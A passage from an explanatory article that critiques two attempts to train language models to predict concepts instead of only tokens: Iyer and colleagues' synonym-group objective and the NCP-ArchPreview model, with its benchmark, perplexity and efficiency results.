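This second objective is highest when every word in the group is equally probable, which isn't quite the same as predicting the concept. It teaches the model that "mommy" is as likely as "mother" in a legal document. Taking the logarithm of the summed probabilities would reward the model for predicting the concept and leave it free to choose the wording. Some of the groups are also loose. Iyer and colleagues include "pie" and "cookie" in their example of synonyms for "cake".

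The results of Iyer and colleagues are more mixed than their claim that concept-trained models consistently beat ordinary ones on seven benchmarks. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best token-trained model scored 87.2 percent and the best concept-trained model 85.5. The two kinds tied on hate speech. Most of the other differences between the best scores are about two percentage points or less, and the best of 32 concept-trained versions would tend to score higher by luck than the best of only eight versions further trained on tokens. The changed objective also made models much worse at ordinary prediction. On YouTube comments, one version had a perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal) of 333, compared with 85 for its token-trained counterpart.

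The complaint about "mom" and "mother" also leaves out the effect of training on many texts. Training on each text rewards only the word its author used, but different authors use different words. A token predictor that matches the data will therefore divide its probability among those words in proportions that suit the context. It can do this whether or not it has a single internal state that represents the concept of a mother.

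A much larger attempt appeared in September 2026. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) describes a model with 8.9 billion weights that predicts tokens and also what its developers call concepts. The first 16 layers process tokens as usual. The model then averages its states over each group of k neighbouring tokens:

cₘ = (1/k) Σ hₜ, with t running over the tokens in group m

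A middle module predicts the average for the next group by combining typical vectors from a learned set. The model adds this prediction to its token states, and 16 further layers use the result to predict the next token. Both predictions count towards the loss.

The model needed 51.3 percent of the training tokens to reach the final pretraining loss of OLMo-3-7B, the open model it is based on. After full pretraining, it scored 2.45 points higher on average across the benchmarks and 5.99 points higher on school mathematics problems. Part of that advantage comes from its larger size. The new model used 85 percent of the computation of an ordinary model of the same size to reach nearly the same training loss.

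These "concepts" differ from a concept like surprise, which can be expressed in different words. The groups have a fixed length, so a boundary can fall in the middle of a phrase or even a word. The objective also doesn't require "astonished" and "taken aback" to lead to similar vectors. The prediction targets are averages of states that the model learns partly by predicting tokens, so the method depends on those states containing something worth predicting.

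Neither project shows that models trained only on tokens lack concepts. Iyer and colleagues started from a model already trained on tokens, and reaching a lower loss faster with one training method doesn't show that the slower method produces different internal states. The NCP-ArchPreview paper says that ordinary models form semantic abstractions as a by-product. Because NCP-ArchPreview and OLMo-3-7B were trained on the same text, researchers could usefully compare them by testing whether either represents the mismatch between how many guests Mara expects in the stories and how many arrive.
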